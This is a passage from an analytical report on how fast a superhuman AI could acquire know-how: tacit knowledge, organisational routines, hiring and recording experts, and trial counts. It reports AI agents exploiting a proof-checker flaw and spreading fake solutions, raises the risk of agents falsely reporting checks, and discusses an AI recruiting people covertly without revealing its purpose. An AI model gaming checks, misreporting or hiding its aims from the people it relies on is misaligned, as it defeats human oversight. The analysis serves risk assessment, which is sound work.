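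Baum thought Collins was probably right about deep learning. He doubted that an advanced AI would need much contact with people, but called the matter difficult to resolve. He cited a survey of specialists he had done about a decade earlier, in which most thought that text or voice would be enough. Four years later, Collins wrote of "startling improvements in language handling", which had happened without machines taking part in human social life.

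His own research suggests why. He holds that people who spend long enough talking with specialists can come to understand a specialism without practising it. When he tested this on himself, gravitational-wave physicists questioned him and could not tell him from one of their own. If conversation can replace practice to that extent, a machine that could follow the conversations might gain most of that understanding too.

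Collins and Thorne take this possibility seriously. They can imagine placing a language model among the physicists to learn from their talk, as Collins did over 45 years. It would still lack the general physics training that comes before the specialism, as Collins does. They also worry that models trained on speech from everywhere, without the boundaries that scientists put around their discussions, would absorb a lot of rubbish. These are serious problems, but they concern which conversations the machine learns from and in what order, so they would delay it rather than block it. The delay could still be long if experts refuse to give the machine access to their conversations. Seminars also take place at human speed, though recordings would help with that.

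Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can already have tacit knowledge, as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. By his definition, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule is not written out anywhere inside it but the same internal structure produces all the answers the rule covers. A network that had memorised each answer separately would not qualify.

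Davies thought that neural networks could not meet his conditions. Budding replies that language models meet a slightly weaker version, because they represent inputs with similar meanings in similar ways and so tend to process them by the same route. Her main evidence is experiments in which researchers edit the part of a model that seems to store a fact. After one edit made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, the model also described visitors passing the Brandenburg Gate on their way to the tower. A single change altered many answers, which suggests that they have a common cause.

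This is a good answer to the claim that a computer can use only knowledge that somebody has put into words for it, but it doesn't answer Collins. Davies's definition concerns how a single system stores what it knows, and the location of the Eiffel Tower is about as explicit as knowledge gets. Collins argues that some knowledge belongs to a group and keeps changing, so a machine with a perfect copy of last year's version would slowly go out of date.

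A more practical objection about AI risk is that people judge many physical projects by whether they work. A pump that moves water works whether or not a community approves of it. Baig and colleagues measured models' agreement with researchers' preferences, so a model could do badly on their test and still be good at choosing experiments whose results anyone can check.

Collective knowledge would still save such a project time. A physicist who knows which papers to ignore doesn't spend a month testing their claims, and an AI without that knowledge would have to run extra trials. It would also need to know how people see things whenever it dealt with them, for example to buy parts, get a permit or persuade a night shift to stay on.

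### Classifying a doubtful item

Someone making the list can sort most items by asking three questions:

| Question | If yes | What the machine needs |
|---|---|---|
| Would a competent outsider get it right after one more sentence, measurement or photograph? | Relational | Someone to ask or watch, or trials to find the detail |
| Do people know what to do, but need practice before they can do it? | Somatic | A capable body and practice with it |
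| Would the right action change if different people were involved and the equipment stayed the same? | Collective | Contact with the group, or many of its past decisions |

An item that gets more than one yes is usually two items. For example, "Call the engineer if the pump sounds wrong" requires hearing the difference, for which a microphone and some examples of failing pumps may be enough. It also requires knowing which problems this particular engineer is willing to come out for. If an item is still hard to classify, it helps to ask how the machine would discover its mistakes. The item is probably relational or somatic if an instrument could reveal them, and probably collective if the only sign would be other people's reactions.

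Treating relational knowledge as collective makes the barrier look higher than it is. The Glasgow physicists' pumping time, for example, was a number that anyone could have copied from a notebook, but it might have been mistaken for part of a Moscow laboratory's craft.

The opposite mistake is harder to notice. Suppose a planner treats the physicists' sense of which papers are fringe as relational, asks them for their criteria and writes a rule that rejects any paper whose authors mostly cite themselves. Collins and Thorne point out that nobody knows where to set the threshold, and that their own paper, which cites Collins a great deal, might fail. Programmers built *expert systems* in much this way in the 1980s, by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into rules. Cheng recounts that these systems worked in some narrow areas but failed as a general approach to AI. Such a rule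 usually handles the cases the expert had in mind during the interview, so it passes its first tests and the planner treats the knowledge as acquired. The planner has then allowed a few days for something that takes a newcomer years to learn, and may not find out until the machine meets a case the expert never thought to mention.

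## Know-how held by organisations and not by any one person

An *organisational routine* is a repeated pattern of work spread over several people, none of whom could carry out or describe the whole pattern. Asking each person in a factory what they can do would miss this know-how, because it depends on how their jobs fit together. If a project depends on such routines, an AI could learn every job involved and still be unable to run the project.

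### Routines as a firm's memory

Routines are the central idea of *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), by the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter. They argued that a firm whose files describe only part of its work stays good at that work mainly by continuing to do it. Each employee knows his own tasks and recognises the signals that call for them, such as a full pallet or a colleague's glance at the clock. What he does next is a signal to somebody else. He doesn't need to know what happens three steps later, and the head of the firm knows the overall plan but not the signals.

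Interviewing every employee separately may therefore not be enough to reconstruct what the organisation knows how to do. Nelson and Winter thought that shared experience links employees' memories, because employees have learned from it how to read one another. *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour* (Egidi, 1995) notes, in discussing their account, that some of what employees do never takes the form of a message. There may also be nobody left who knows why a step is done. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) describes firms as learning by turning conclusions from their history into routines, so a clerk may still be making a check that was introduced before he was hired, in response to an accident.

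However, part of a routine is often written down. *Routines and Other Recurring Action Patterns of Organizations* (Cohen, Burkhart and colleagues, 1996) reports a workshop discussion of the kanban system, in which cards signal when each workstation in a factory should produce more. According to one comment in the report, there is more in the system than workers or engineers can put into words. But the system also relies on explicit rules, such as stopping when no card authorises more work, and on a carefully designed workplace. An AI could copy the rules and the cards, which would leave it less to discover.

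### A card game that two people learn together

Cohen and Bacdayan (1994), in *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, had pairs of people develop routines in a laboratory by playing a card game with the two, three and four of hearts and of clubs. Each player holds one card, and the other four lie on a board, two face down and two face up. One of the face-up cards is in the target position, and the pair completes the hand by getting the two of hearts there. The players take turns to swap their card for one on the board, or pass. One player, Colorkeeper, can swap with the target only if the two cards have the same suit, and the other, Numberkeeper, only if they have the same number. The players earn money as a pair, and earn more by finishing quickly in few moves.

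Egidi repeated the experiment with 32 pairs and published every move they made on one deal. Colorkeeper held the two of hearts and Numberkeeper the four of clubs. The three of clubs was in the target position, and the two of clubs lay face up beside it. Five pairs finished in four moves:

1. Colorkeeper swapped the two of hearts for the two of clubs.
2. Numberkeeper picked up the two of hearts.
3. Colorkeeper put the two of clubs on the target, replacing the three of clubs.
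4. Numberkeeper put the two of hearts on the target, replacing the two of clubs.

Six other pairs took five moves and did almost the opposite. Colorkeeper kept the two of hearts and passed while Numberkeeper found the three of hearts and put it on the target. Colorkeeper could then put down the two. One pair still hadn't finished after 20 moves.

So whether Colorkeeper should give away the winning card depends on what Numberkeeper is about to do, and the players can't discuss it. Someone who studied only the best Colorkeepers would find that some gave the card away and others kept it, and might conclude that the choice made no difference. A machine trained on a Colorkeeper from one good pair and a Numberkeeper from another could play badly even if it copied both perfectly.

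With practice, pairs in the original experiment developed joint habits. *Dynamic Capabilities and Their Characteristic Qualities* (Wollersheim and Heimeriks) lists the four signs of a routine that Cohen and Bacdayan looked for: reliable results, speed, repeated sequences of moves, and occasional use of a sequence that was not the best available. Cohen and Bacdayan then swapped the players' roles and made the two of clubs the card they had to get to the target. According to *Perceiving and Remembering Routine Action* (Cohen, 2012), the experiment showed that routines are fast, fade slowly and are sometimes set off in the wrong situation. In a later experiment with the same game, players who had trained on deals that favoured one strategy kept using it on deals where it was inefficient.

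Psychologists had already found these properties in *procedural memory*, memory for how to do things rather than for facts. People use it quickly and with little attention, but find it hard to put into words. Cohen and Bacdayan concluded that each player stores their own part of the routine this way. Cohen's favourite example of a routine carried out at the wrong time is from the Cuban missile crisis, when Soviet soldiers who had been told to land at Havana unnoticed put on civilian clothes, then formed neat ranks on the dock and marched away.

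The resemblance to procedural memory is indirect evidence, and it doesn't show that the players couldn't describe their habits. Egidi says his experiment could not establish whether they were aware of the rules they followed. He wrote out the good strategies himself, in a seven-line table that lists which player should look for which card and which player should reveal it. None of the players needed to know the whole table, but someone who knew the rules and had a record of both players' moves could work it out. To learn a routine from recordings, a machine would need simultaneous recordings of everyone involved, including what each of them could see.

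Replacing a simple routine may not take long either. Wollersheim and Heimeriks made the same change to the game with 84 pairs. The session lasted only about 40 minutes, yet some pairs earned more after the change than before it, even in the half that coped less well.

### Surgeons who operate at several hospitals

A hospital's routines take longer to learn than a card game, and mistakes can kill people. In *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, Huckman and Pisano (2006) studied heart surgeons in Pennsylvania, many of whom worked at more than one hospital. The nurses, technicians and other team members usually worked for only one, which let Huckman and Pisano compare the same surgeon working with different teams at nearly the same time.

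An earlier version of the study, *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (2003), covers more than 38,000 coronary bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals in 1994 and 1995. In an average quarter, about 30% of the surgeons operated at two or more hospitals. Huckman and Pisano modelled ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the patient would die in hospital, as a weighted sum of how many bypass operations the surgeon had done at that hospital in the previous quarter, how many he had done elsewhere, and how ill the patient was. Other versions of the model also allowed for the past death rates of the surgeon and the hospital.

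Recent practice seemed to help surgeons only at the hospital where they had done it. When a surgeon's recent operations at a hospital rose by one standard deviation, a patient's predicted chance of death there fell by 0.34 percentage points, from an average of 1.8%. The same increase in the surgeon's operations at other hospitals lowered it by only 0.01 points, which could easily be chance.

One explanation is that the surgeon and the team get used to each other. Huckman and Pisano cite earlier research in which experienced surgical teams could operate with very little talking. Another is that a surgeon who brings a hospital a lot of business may get its best nurses and anaesthetists. To separate the two, Huckman and Pisano controlled for the surgeon's share of all the hospital's bypass operations. More operations at the same hospital were still associated with fewer deaths, but the association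 was no longer statistically different from that for operations elsewhere. They call the evidence for familiarity "preliminary" in the abstract of their 2006 article (quoted in Healthcare Economist, 2009). A hospital may also send more patients to a surgeon who does well there. Using the previous quarter's operations reduces this problem, but would not remove a lasting difference between hospitals.

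The effect was also fairly small. Huckman and Pisano estimated that moving all these surgeons' patients to the hospital where each surgeon operated most would prevent about 12 deaths a year, out of 598 in the state. The surgeons evidently took most of their skill with them. But they were joining teams that already worked well together, and the study includes no case where the surgeon, nurses and technicians were all new. An AI that replaced one team member would be in much the same position as a visiting surgeon, but if it replaced everyone at once, it would lose the routines that help a visitor fit in.

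### Asking the staff

An AI could begin to learn an organisation's routines by asking people about them. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model that questions employees about a company's data. The model starts with a table's name and column headings. After each answer, it updates its description of the table, scores the description out of ten, looks for gaps and chooses the next question or the next person to ask. In 864 simulations, it recovered all the information 94.9% of the time, and could do so without reaching the only specialist who had known everything at the start.

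This is encouraging for knowledge that is scattered among many people, but the employees were also language models, and each piece of information was a fact that somebody could state, which makes it relational tacit knowledge in the terms used earlier. By contrast, a card player asked why he gave away the two of hearts might say that it usually works. That would be true, but the questioner would still need to know what his partner does next.

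### An organisation made of AI copies

An AI may not need to learn the human routines, because many copies of it could form their own organisation and divide the work in their own way. The players in the card game need a routine because neither can see the other's card or ask about it. Two copies of an AI that shared everything they saw could look at both cards and work out the best moves. Some routines in factories and hospitals probably exist for similar reasons, since people forget things, go home at night and don't know everything their colleagues know.

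Anthropic's Frontier Red Team expects AI agents to run some institutions entirely, where they are faster or cheaper than people. These institutions may not work well, because agents don't always share what they know. In a recent test, groups of four agents had to make a decision when only one of them had the crucial fact. With most models, the groups chose correctly about 17% to 36% of the time, and with the best model, about 85% of the time. A single agent given all the facts was right almost every time. Putting everything into one shared memory might solve this problem for four agents, but that would be harder for thousands working at once in a large plant.

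Agents also pick up habits that nobody designed, some of them useful. When Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures, one agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs, according to the technology site tbreak. Fake solutions spread through the agents' shared library and covered all the remaining problems within 27 minutes. Other agents checked the fakes, warned their peers and refused to continue, although no person had asked them to. Bau Lab (2026) describes an agent that noticed someone repeatedly trying to manipulate it and warned another agent. The two then agreed on a more cautious policy.

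Copying a cheat is simpler than running a hospital ward, and none of these experiments measured whether a team of agents got better at physical work by working together. But DeepMind's agents acquired a shared habit in minutes, while a surgical team might take months. The test with groups of four also suggests that testing one agent alone is a poor way to predict what a group will do. A habit of reporting checks that nobody has made would be especially harmful in a power station, where the AI might not discover the false reports until a pump failed.

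Even a well-run organisation of AI copies would have to deal with other people's routines as long as it depended on outside suppliers, customers and regulators. Suppose the dispatcher at a steelworks' ore supplier always phones the furnace manager before sending an unusual batch, and neither firm has written this down. If an AI replaces the furnace manager, the dispatcher may not know whom to call, or may not bother. The AI could take over the supplier's work too, but that would include running a mine.

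### Telling whether a project depends on routines

The best evidence is how competent people perform after changing jobs. If an experienced newcomer works as well as everyone else within a day, the job probably depends little on local routines. If every newcomer needs three months, however good they were elsewhere, they have something local to learn. That could be a quirk of the equipment, so it helps to know how a whole crew performed after moving to a similar plant. If the crew did well immediately, it probably brought the know-how with it; otherwise it probably had to learn about the machines.

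Where nobody has moved, an investigator can ask each employee to write down what prompts him to start each task and who uses the result, then compare the answers. If the night shift waits for a signal that nobody on the day shift remembers giving, he has found a gap. He should not treat every stable feature of the organisation as a routine, though. According to a comment in the workshop report by Cohen and colleagues, Nelson and Winter's comparison of routines to DNA encourages that mistake. The investigator can also ask whether a different arrangement would produce the same output. If so, an AI can replace the routine with its own, which it could not do with collective tacit knowledge such as a profession's idea of good work.

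An estimate that counts only individual skills can be badly wrong. Suppose a plant has 40 jobs and 60 important handovers between them. If a machine does each job correctly in 99.5% of shifts, and errors are independent, all 40 jobs go well in 0.995⁴⁰, or about 82%, of shifts. But if each handover succeeds only 98% of the time, the whole shift goes well in 0.995⁴⁰ × 0.98⁶⁰, or about 24%, of cases. The machine also can't practise a handover properly until it can do the jobs on both sides, so much of the time needed to learn handovers is added to the time needed to learn the jobs. How much this adds depends on how often the work is done. Card players can practise together dozens of times in an hour, whereas the average Pennsylvania surgeon who split his time between hospitals did about 33 bypass operations a quarter across all of them.

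Estimates of the delay can also be too high. A plant may have an elaborate routine for handing over between shifts, which new supervisors take months to learn. An AI that runs continuously doesn't need this routine, so the estimate shouldn't include those months.

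## Hiring or recording people who have the know-how

An AI with money could pay people who already have the know-how. They could do the work, teach the AI, or let it record them. A few weeks of working side by side settled the sapphire dispute, so this can be much quicker than rediscovering the know-how. The time saved depends on how much know-how people can take to a new employer, and on whether the right people accept the offer.

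### Star analysts who changed banks

Stock analysts seem able to take all their know-how with them when they change banks. They write reports on one industry for big investors, and after a move they usually cover the same industry for the same clients and still work in New York. In *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004) report that 85% of the people they interviewed on Wall Street thought an analyst's performance did not depend on the bank.

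They checked this against the annual rankings in *Institutional Investor*, a magazine that asks money managers which analysts have helped them most and lists the top four in each industry. Between 1988 and 1996, 1,052 analysts from 78 American investment banks made the list. When these analysts changed employers, their performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later.

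Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, found the steepest declines in performance among analysts who moved to weaker banks and among those who moved alone. Analysts who moved between equally capable banks did worse for two years and then caught up. Those who moved to a stronger bank, or took colleagues with them, had no significant decline.

One analyst who left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days trying to get information that his assistant at Merrill would have got from the company in less than an hour. He could still analyse companies, but some of what had looked like his own skill was his assistant's.

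The rankings are based on clients' votes, though, so they also measure how well clients know an analyst. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What It Takes to Make 'Star' Hires Pay Off*, which draws on the same research, notes that analysts benefit from good salespeople, who make them known to clients. A star who moves to a smaller bank may therefore drop from first to third even if their reports are just as good. If so, the 20% overstates how much know-how stayed behind. The result for analysts who took colleagues with them is also less clear, because a bank willing to hire a whole team was probably generous in other ways too.

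Hiring a team doesn't always work, either. When the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in 1990, the head of its equity business took 70 people with him to County NatWest. Most of the stars left within two years. Across the whole study, about 36% of the analysts who moved left their new bank within three years, and another 29% left in the next two. An employer who needs the know-how for longer has to learn it from these people before they leave, or keep hiring.

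The analysts who did worst after changing jobs were those who moved alone to a weaker organisation. An AI that hired one experienced operator to run an unfamiliar power station would be asking him to make the same kind of move, so it would do better to hire a whole shift. Groysberg and colleagues partly blame the analysts' troubles on resentful new colleagues, who avoided the highly paid newcomer and kept information from him. Copies of an AI would have no reason to resent his pay, so that problem would not arise. The surgeons who operated at several hospitals also seem to have kept most of their skill when they changed teams, so in an established trade I expect a hired expert to be useful within days and fully effective within months or a couple of years.

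### Former ASML engineers in Shenzhen

The Dutch company ASML is the only firm that makes commercial extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on advanced chips. Each machine fires lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second to produce the light, then focuses it with mirrors that take months to make. ASML has never sold one to a customer in China. But Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), citing two people who knew about the project, reports that a team of former ASML engineers finished a prototype in a secret laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025.

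In 2019, China began an aggressive drive to recruit semiconductor experts from abroad, offering home-purchase subsidies and signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. The Shenzhen team included Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired from ASML. Another recruit, Lin Nan, had been ASML's head of light source technology, and his team at a Shanghai institute filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Reuters' sources thought reverse-engineering the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans' intimate knowledge of it.

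The prototype produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not made a working chip. It was many times larger than ASML's machine because attempts to match that machine's size had failed. The biggest shortfall was in the optics, which ASML buys from the German company Zeiss. ASML's engineers had therefore probably learned how to use the mirrors but not how to make them. A research institute in Changchun had to develop a substitute, which still needed a lot of refinement. For other parts, the project took apart older ASML machines and bought components second-hand.

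Recruiting from one company therefore brought in that company's know-how and much less of its suppliers'. ASML has about 5,100 suppliers, and an EUV machine has more than 100,000 components (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026, *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*). An AI trying to copy the machine by hiring would need people from many of these firms. Export controls also explain part of the difficulty, since the project could not order the mirrors. An AI that could buy them from Zeiss would not need to know how Zeiss makes them.

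News from 2026 fits this picture. In August, James (2026) reported in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* that the EUV prototype had still made no chips. In October, a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, unveiled a separate 15-watt EUV light source. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, put the light source three to five years from mass production, with power and long-term stability as the main problems.

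China has made more progress with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older and less precise type. It has started producing its own, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools*. But optics are a problem here too. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the leading Chinese DUV machine contains Zeiss lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML.

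Forecasts for the EUV machine differ partly because they are about different achievements:

| Who made the forecast | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, according to Reuters | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project, according to Reuters | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Low and colleagues | EUV machines not yet ready for commercial use | By 2030 |
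| Low and colleagues | Large-scale commercial chipmaking | Late 2030s, as a starting point for forecasts |

*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) cites experts who are more doubtful and do not expect a viable machine within ten years. ASML itself took 18 years to get from the first row to the last, with a working prototype in 2001 and the first commercial chips in 2019. In an interview that AIChief reposted, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the company needed 20 years of hard work after its first EUV picture. He has a commercial interest in making rivals look far behind, but the dates support his claim.

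The number of years the recruits saved is hard to calculate. If the Chinese project finished in 2038, it would have taken 13 years to get from prototype to commercial chips, compared with ASML's 18. But Low and colleagues based their date on ASML's pace, so the comparison is partly circular. Any saving could also have come from the Chinese engineers knowing from the start that EUV lithography could work, and having pieces of real machines to study. The case does support the view that recruitment helped a new organisation get a very difficult machine running about six years after the hiring drive began. Nobody has yet shown that recruitment shortens the next stage, in which the toolmaker and chipmakers spend years making the machine reliable.

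### Paying experts to teach a model

AI companies already buy know-how in much smaller pieces. They pay programmers, doctors and other specialists to write tasks and good answers to them, and to grade a model's attempts. A model can learn from enough grades to predict verdicts that nobody has fully explained, just as it can from conference decisions or votes on jokes. The company can then train its AI to produce work that would score well. The predictions are least reliable for work unlike anything the experts have graded.

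Another method is to show a model what experts did and ask it to work out their rules. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried this with maths tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They used online conversations in which a child in the first to fifth grade makes a mistake, each with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step guide: identify the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. It produced an eight-step guide, which included acknowledging the child's effort before correcting the mistake.

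The researchers then gave people with no experience of maths tutoring the guide from the interviews, GPT-4o's guide, or no guide. Each person replied to five children's mistakes, and GPT-4o scored the replies out of ten for usefulness and for how caring they were. On average, novices without a guide scored 0.84 points below the experts. Those with the guide from the interviews scored 0.43 points below, and those with GPT-4o's guide scored about the same as the experts. A third guide, which GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations, did no better than the one from the interviews, so the model had learned something from the experts' behaviour.

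GPT-4o had mostly learned to be encouraging. Novices using its guide wrote clearly more caring replies than those using the interview guide, but not significantly more useful ones. About 60% of the replies written with GPT-4o's guide opened with something like "Good try". An expert could easily have suggested this in an interview. The interview guide mentioned encouragement only as one option in lists of about ten, so it may have done worse because somebody wrote up the experts' answers badly. In a related test, GPT-4o itself wrote replies using general tutoring tips from a college website. These scored as well overall as replies it wrote with its own guide, though they were less useful.

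Nobody measured whether the children learned more. Eight experienced tutors checked a sample of the scores and agreed fairly well with GPT-4o overall, but less well about usefulness, which matters most here. The paper's title therefore claims too much. But the experiment shows that a model can find a usable rule by studying what experts do, without asking them. The skill of the model seems to matter, since the guides produced by Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model from 2024, did not help. A superhuman learner would presumably find more in the same 320 conversations, if the relevant details were in them. Nearly everything an online tutor does is in the text, which is not true of a welder.

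The checking was also cheap. Cho and colleagues paid the tutors the equivalent of $1.50 per graded reply, so 100,000 grades would cost $150,000. An engineer who can judge an EUV mirror would charge far more and might not have time to give that many grades.

### Recording people at work

For manual skills, robot makers film people doing a job or have them operate a robot by remote control. Remote operation records each image from the robot's cameras with the command the operator sent at that moment, so a neural network can learn to predict the command from the image. Filming people is easier because they can go on with their normal work, but the film doesn't show how hard they pressed, and a robot's hand may not be able to make the same movement.

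Reuters describes a team of about 100 recent graduates at the Shenzhen project who take apart and reassemble components from lithography machines while a camera films each desk. Those who succeed get a bonus. If each graduate works 2,000 hours a year, the cameras record 200,000 hours a year in total. Reuters does not mention anyone training an AI on the film, but it would be well suited to that because it includes failed attempts and the bonuses identify the successful ones. The graduates did not have the know-how when they started. If experts refused to help, an AI could likewise pay capable beginners to work something out while it watched.

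Recording captures what people do every day much better than what they do in an emergency. Suppose a certain fault occurs once a year in each of 50 similar power stations. Filming all 50 control rooms would catch it about four times in a month and about 50 times in a year, but a year of filming adds a year to the delay. Operators who remember earlier faults could describe them, but their descriptions would again leave things out.

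### When the AI is the employer

An AI that needed physical work done could advertise a job, send instructions and pay when it received a photograph of the result. This should work for reading a meter or delivering a parcel, where almost anyone can follow the instructions and the photograph shows whether they did. It would work less well for a weld that has to hold high pressure, because a photograph cannot show cracks inside the metal. The AI would also need to pay for an X-ray of the weld, or for a sample that somebody could cut open.

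An AI would also have to find someone with the skill. Scientists trying to build a TEA laser failed when they learned from go-betweens who had all the details but had never built one, and an AI could easily make the same mistake by trusting a confident applicant who lacks the skill. It could search by asking employees whom they recommend. In the simulated companies that Zuin and colleagues built, the AI agent started with junior employees and moved anyone they recommended to the top of its list. Real employees, however, may recommend a friend or someone who left years ago. A practical test, such as asking applicants to repair a pump with a known fault, would be a useful check.

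Skilled people may also refuse, especially if they suspect what the work is for. Other people may notice the recruiting. Two ASML employees told Reuters that Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that helps coordinate the project, had been approaching them since at least 2020, and Dutch intelligence has publicly warned about such recruitment. Employers can forbid former staff from sharing secrets, but such bans are hard to enforce. ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer in 2019, but he filed for bankruptcy and continues to work in Beijing with government support.

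A government protected the Shenzhen recruits and gave them identity cards in false names. An AI acting without any state's help could not offer that, although it could pay well and hide behind a company. How much it would lose if its workers left depends on what it had hired them to do. Workers who run a power station can shut it down by walking out, but if they have already spent a year teaching robots to run it, their leaving might not make much difference.

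People's refusal to help an AI is a weak defence if they don't know what they are helping with. Huawei keeps its semiconductor teams isolated from one another, and few of its employees know the full scope of the work. A technician who teaches a robot to replace pump seals would have even less reason to be suspicious, because thousands of legitimate businesses want robots that can do this. An AI could therefore probably get all the help it wanted with common skills without revealing its purpose.

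People with rare skills are harder to hire discreetly. If only a few dozen people know how to finish a certain kind of mirror, their employer will notice when several resign, and they may recognise one another at the new job. One ASML veteran who joined the Shenzhen project recognised former colleagues there, despite their false names. Isolating teams also makes the work harder, because people who cannot see the rest of the machine are less likely to notice that their part won't fit. An AI that supervised every team could compare their work and catch some of these mistakes, but only where the teams had reported or recorded the relevant details.

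## How many physical trials a fast learner needs

An AI has to learn by trial and error whatever it can't learn by hiring or recording people. The number of trials it needs depends on its *sample efficiency*, which is how much it improves with each one. By assumption, a superhuman learner needs fewer trials than the best people. But if people need a thousand, it could need five hundred or none, and the delay would be very different.

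### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Yudkowsky has long argued that people learn very little from the evidence they have. His short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is set in a world where the average IQ is 140. One day the stars start to brighten or dim, one each second, and over a month and a half they transmit about 4.2 million bits. Scientists work out that the bits form a flat picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. More pictures follow at ten-year intervals, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the scientists expect. The senders turn out to be slower and less intelligent than the humans, who eventually outwit them.

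Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that the first few frames rule out a great deal, but that once 20 frames have shown a steady acceleration, the 21st adds almost nothing. No number of frames would show that two apples attract each other, because a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder than they pull on each other. To measure that kind of force, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a special balance and a cage to keep out draughts.

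Yudkowsky claimed only that the AI would think of the theory, not that it would know the theory was true. He also accepts that an observation carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. This concession matters more for know-how than the apple example does. An AI can read about general relativity in a textbook, but it could study a power station's logs forever without learning the condition of a valve that no sensor measures and that hasn't affected anything yet. Even the humans in the story read the aliens' physics papers before they act, so they depend on someone else's experiments.

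Yudkowsky and Soares make a more careful case in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book. They accept that a very fast thinker would sometimes have to wait for results. They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel by horse. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to an hour and 12 minutes, rather than 18 minutes, because the shopping still takes an hour.

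They still think experiments would limit an AI much less than most people expect, because it could often find the answer in old data or separate the effects in a test that changed many things at once. It could also skip the test by building something that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right. They say engineers did this with GPS satellites by programming in one clock that allowed for relativity and one that didn't.

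Reasoning from old data can sometimes replace a new test. Einstein's theory of general relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit before astronomers tested the theory at the 1919 eclipse, so careful thinkers didn't have to wait for the eclipse to evaluate it. But this depended on astronomers having recorded Mercury's position very precisely for a long time, and a particular factory may have no comparable record of the things that matter there.

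Lee thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's own book contains the counterargument. In a passage that Understanding AI quotes, they write that if evolution ran again, it would produce something quite different from the peacock's tail, and that "you can't predict the specifics no matter how clever you are." Lee sees a tension between this and their confidence that an AI could design new organisms that behave as intended. The passage fits his view that experiments keep surprising even the smartest people.

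He is probably right that a fast learner needs some physical trials. But regular surprises don't show that it needs many, because a learner that picks its trials well will be surprised often. It learns nothing from a result it was certain of in advance, and it learns most from a pass-or-fail trial when it thinks the two outcomes equally likely.

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), Heninger and Johnson argue that there are systems that no mind, however intelligent, could predict for long. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every d days, an initial error e becomes e × 2^(t/d) after t days. With a doubling time of one day, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend a reliable forecast by only ten days. Their main example is the weather, where forecasts more than about ten days ahead are worse than a guess based on past climate.

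Several commenters replied that people can control things they can't predict. A good pinball player avoids the chaotic parts of the table and keeps the ball where she can still influence it. A boiler operator can't predict how the flame will flicker but can keep the boiler at the right temperature. Another commenter added that this kind of control works only as long as someone keeps intervening. For a chaotic process, then, an AI may need good sensors and quick controls more than extra trials. Chaos is a serious obstacle mainly when the AI has to act once and then leave the system alone.

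### The fewest trials that could be enough

Information theory gives a lower limit on the number of trials. Suppose a process has ten settings, such as temperature and pressure, each with ten possible values, for a total of 10¹⁰ recipes. If only one works and all are equally likely at the start, finding it takes log₂(10¹⁰), or about 33.2, bits of information. One bit is what we learn from a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

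A pass-or-fail trial gives at most one bit, so 33 trials can distinguish at most 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, recipes. If there are more possible recipes than that, a learner needs at least 34 trials to be sure which is right. A trial whose reading separates 32 levels gives up to five bits. Six of these trials can distinguish at most about 1.1 billion recipes, so the learner needs at least seven.

No learner can beat these limits, and real searches usually need far more trials. A trial gives a full bit of information only if it has an even chance of passing. If only one of the ten billion recipes works, the first trial has a one in ten billion chance of passing. If each failure rules out only the recipe tried, even a superintelligence would need about five billion trials on average.

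Partial results make the search much shorter. Suppose each setting has its own gauge, which shows after a trial whether the value was higher than the right one. The learner can then halve the remaining values each time and find the right one in at most four trials. Doing this for one setting after another takes up to 40 trials, but adjusting all ten at once takes at most four. Yudkowsky and Soares have this kind of test in mind when they say that an AI could change many things at once. Adjusting the settings together works less well if they affect one another, for example if the right temperature depends on the pressure.

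Errors in the results also increase the number of trials needed. If one pass-or-fail result in ten is wrong, each trial gives at most 0.53 bits of information, and the minimum rises from 34 trials to about 63.

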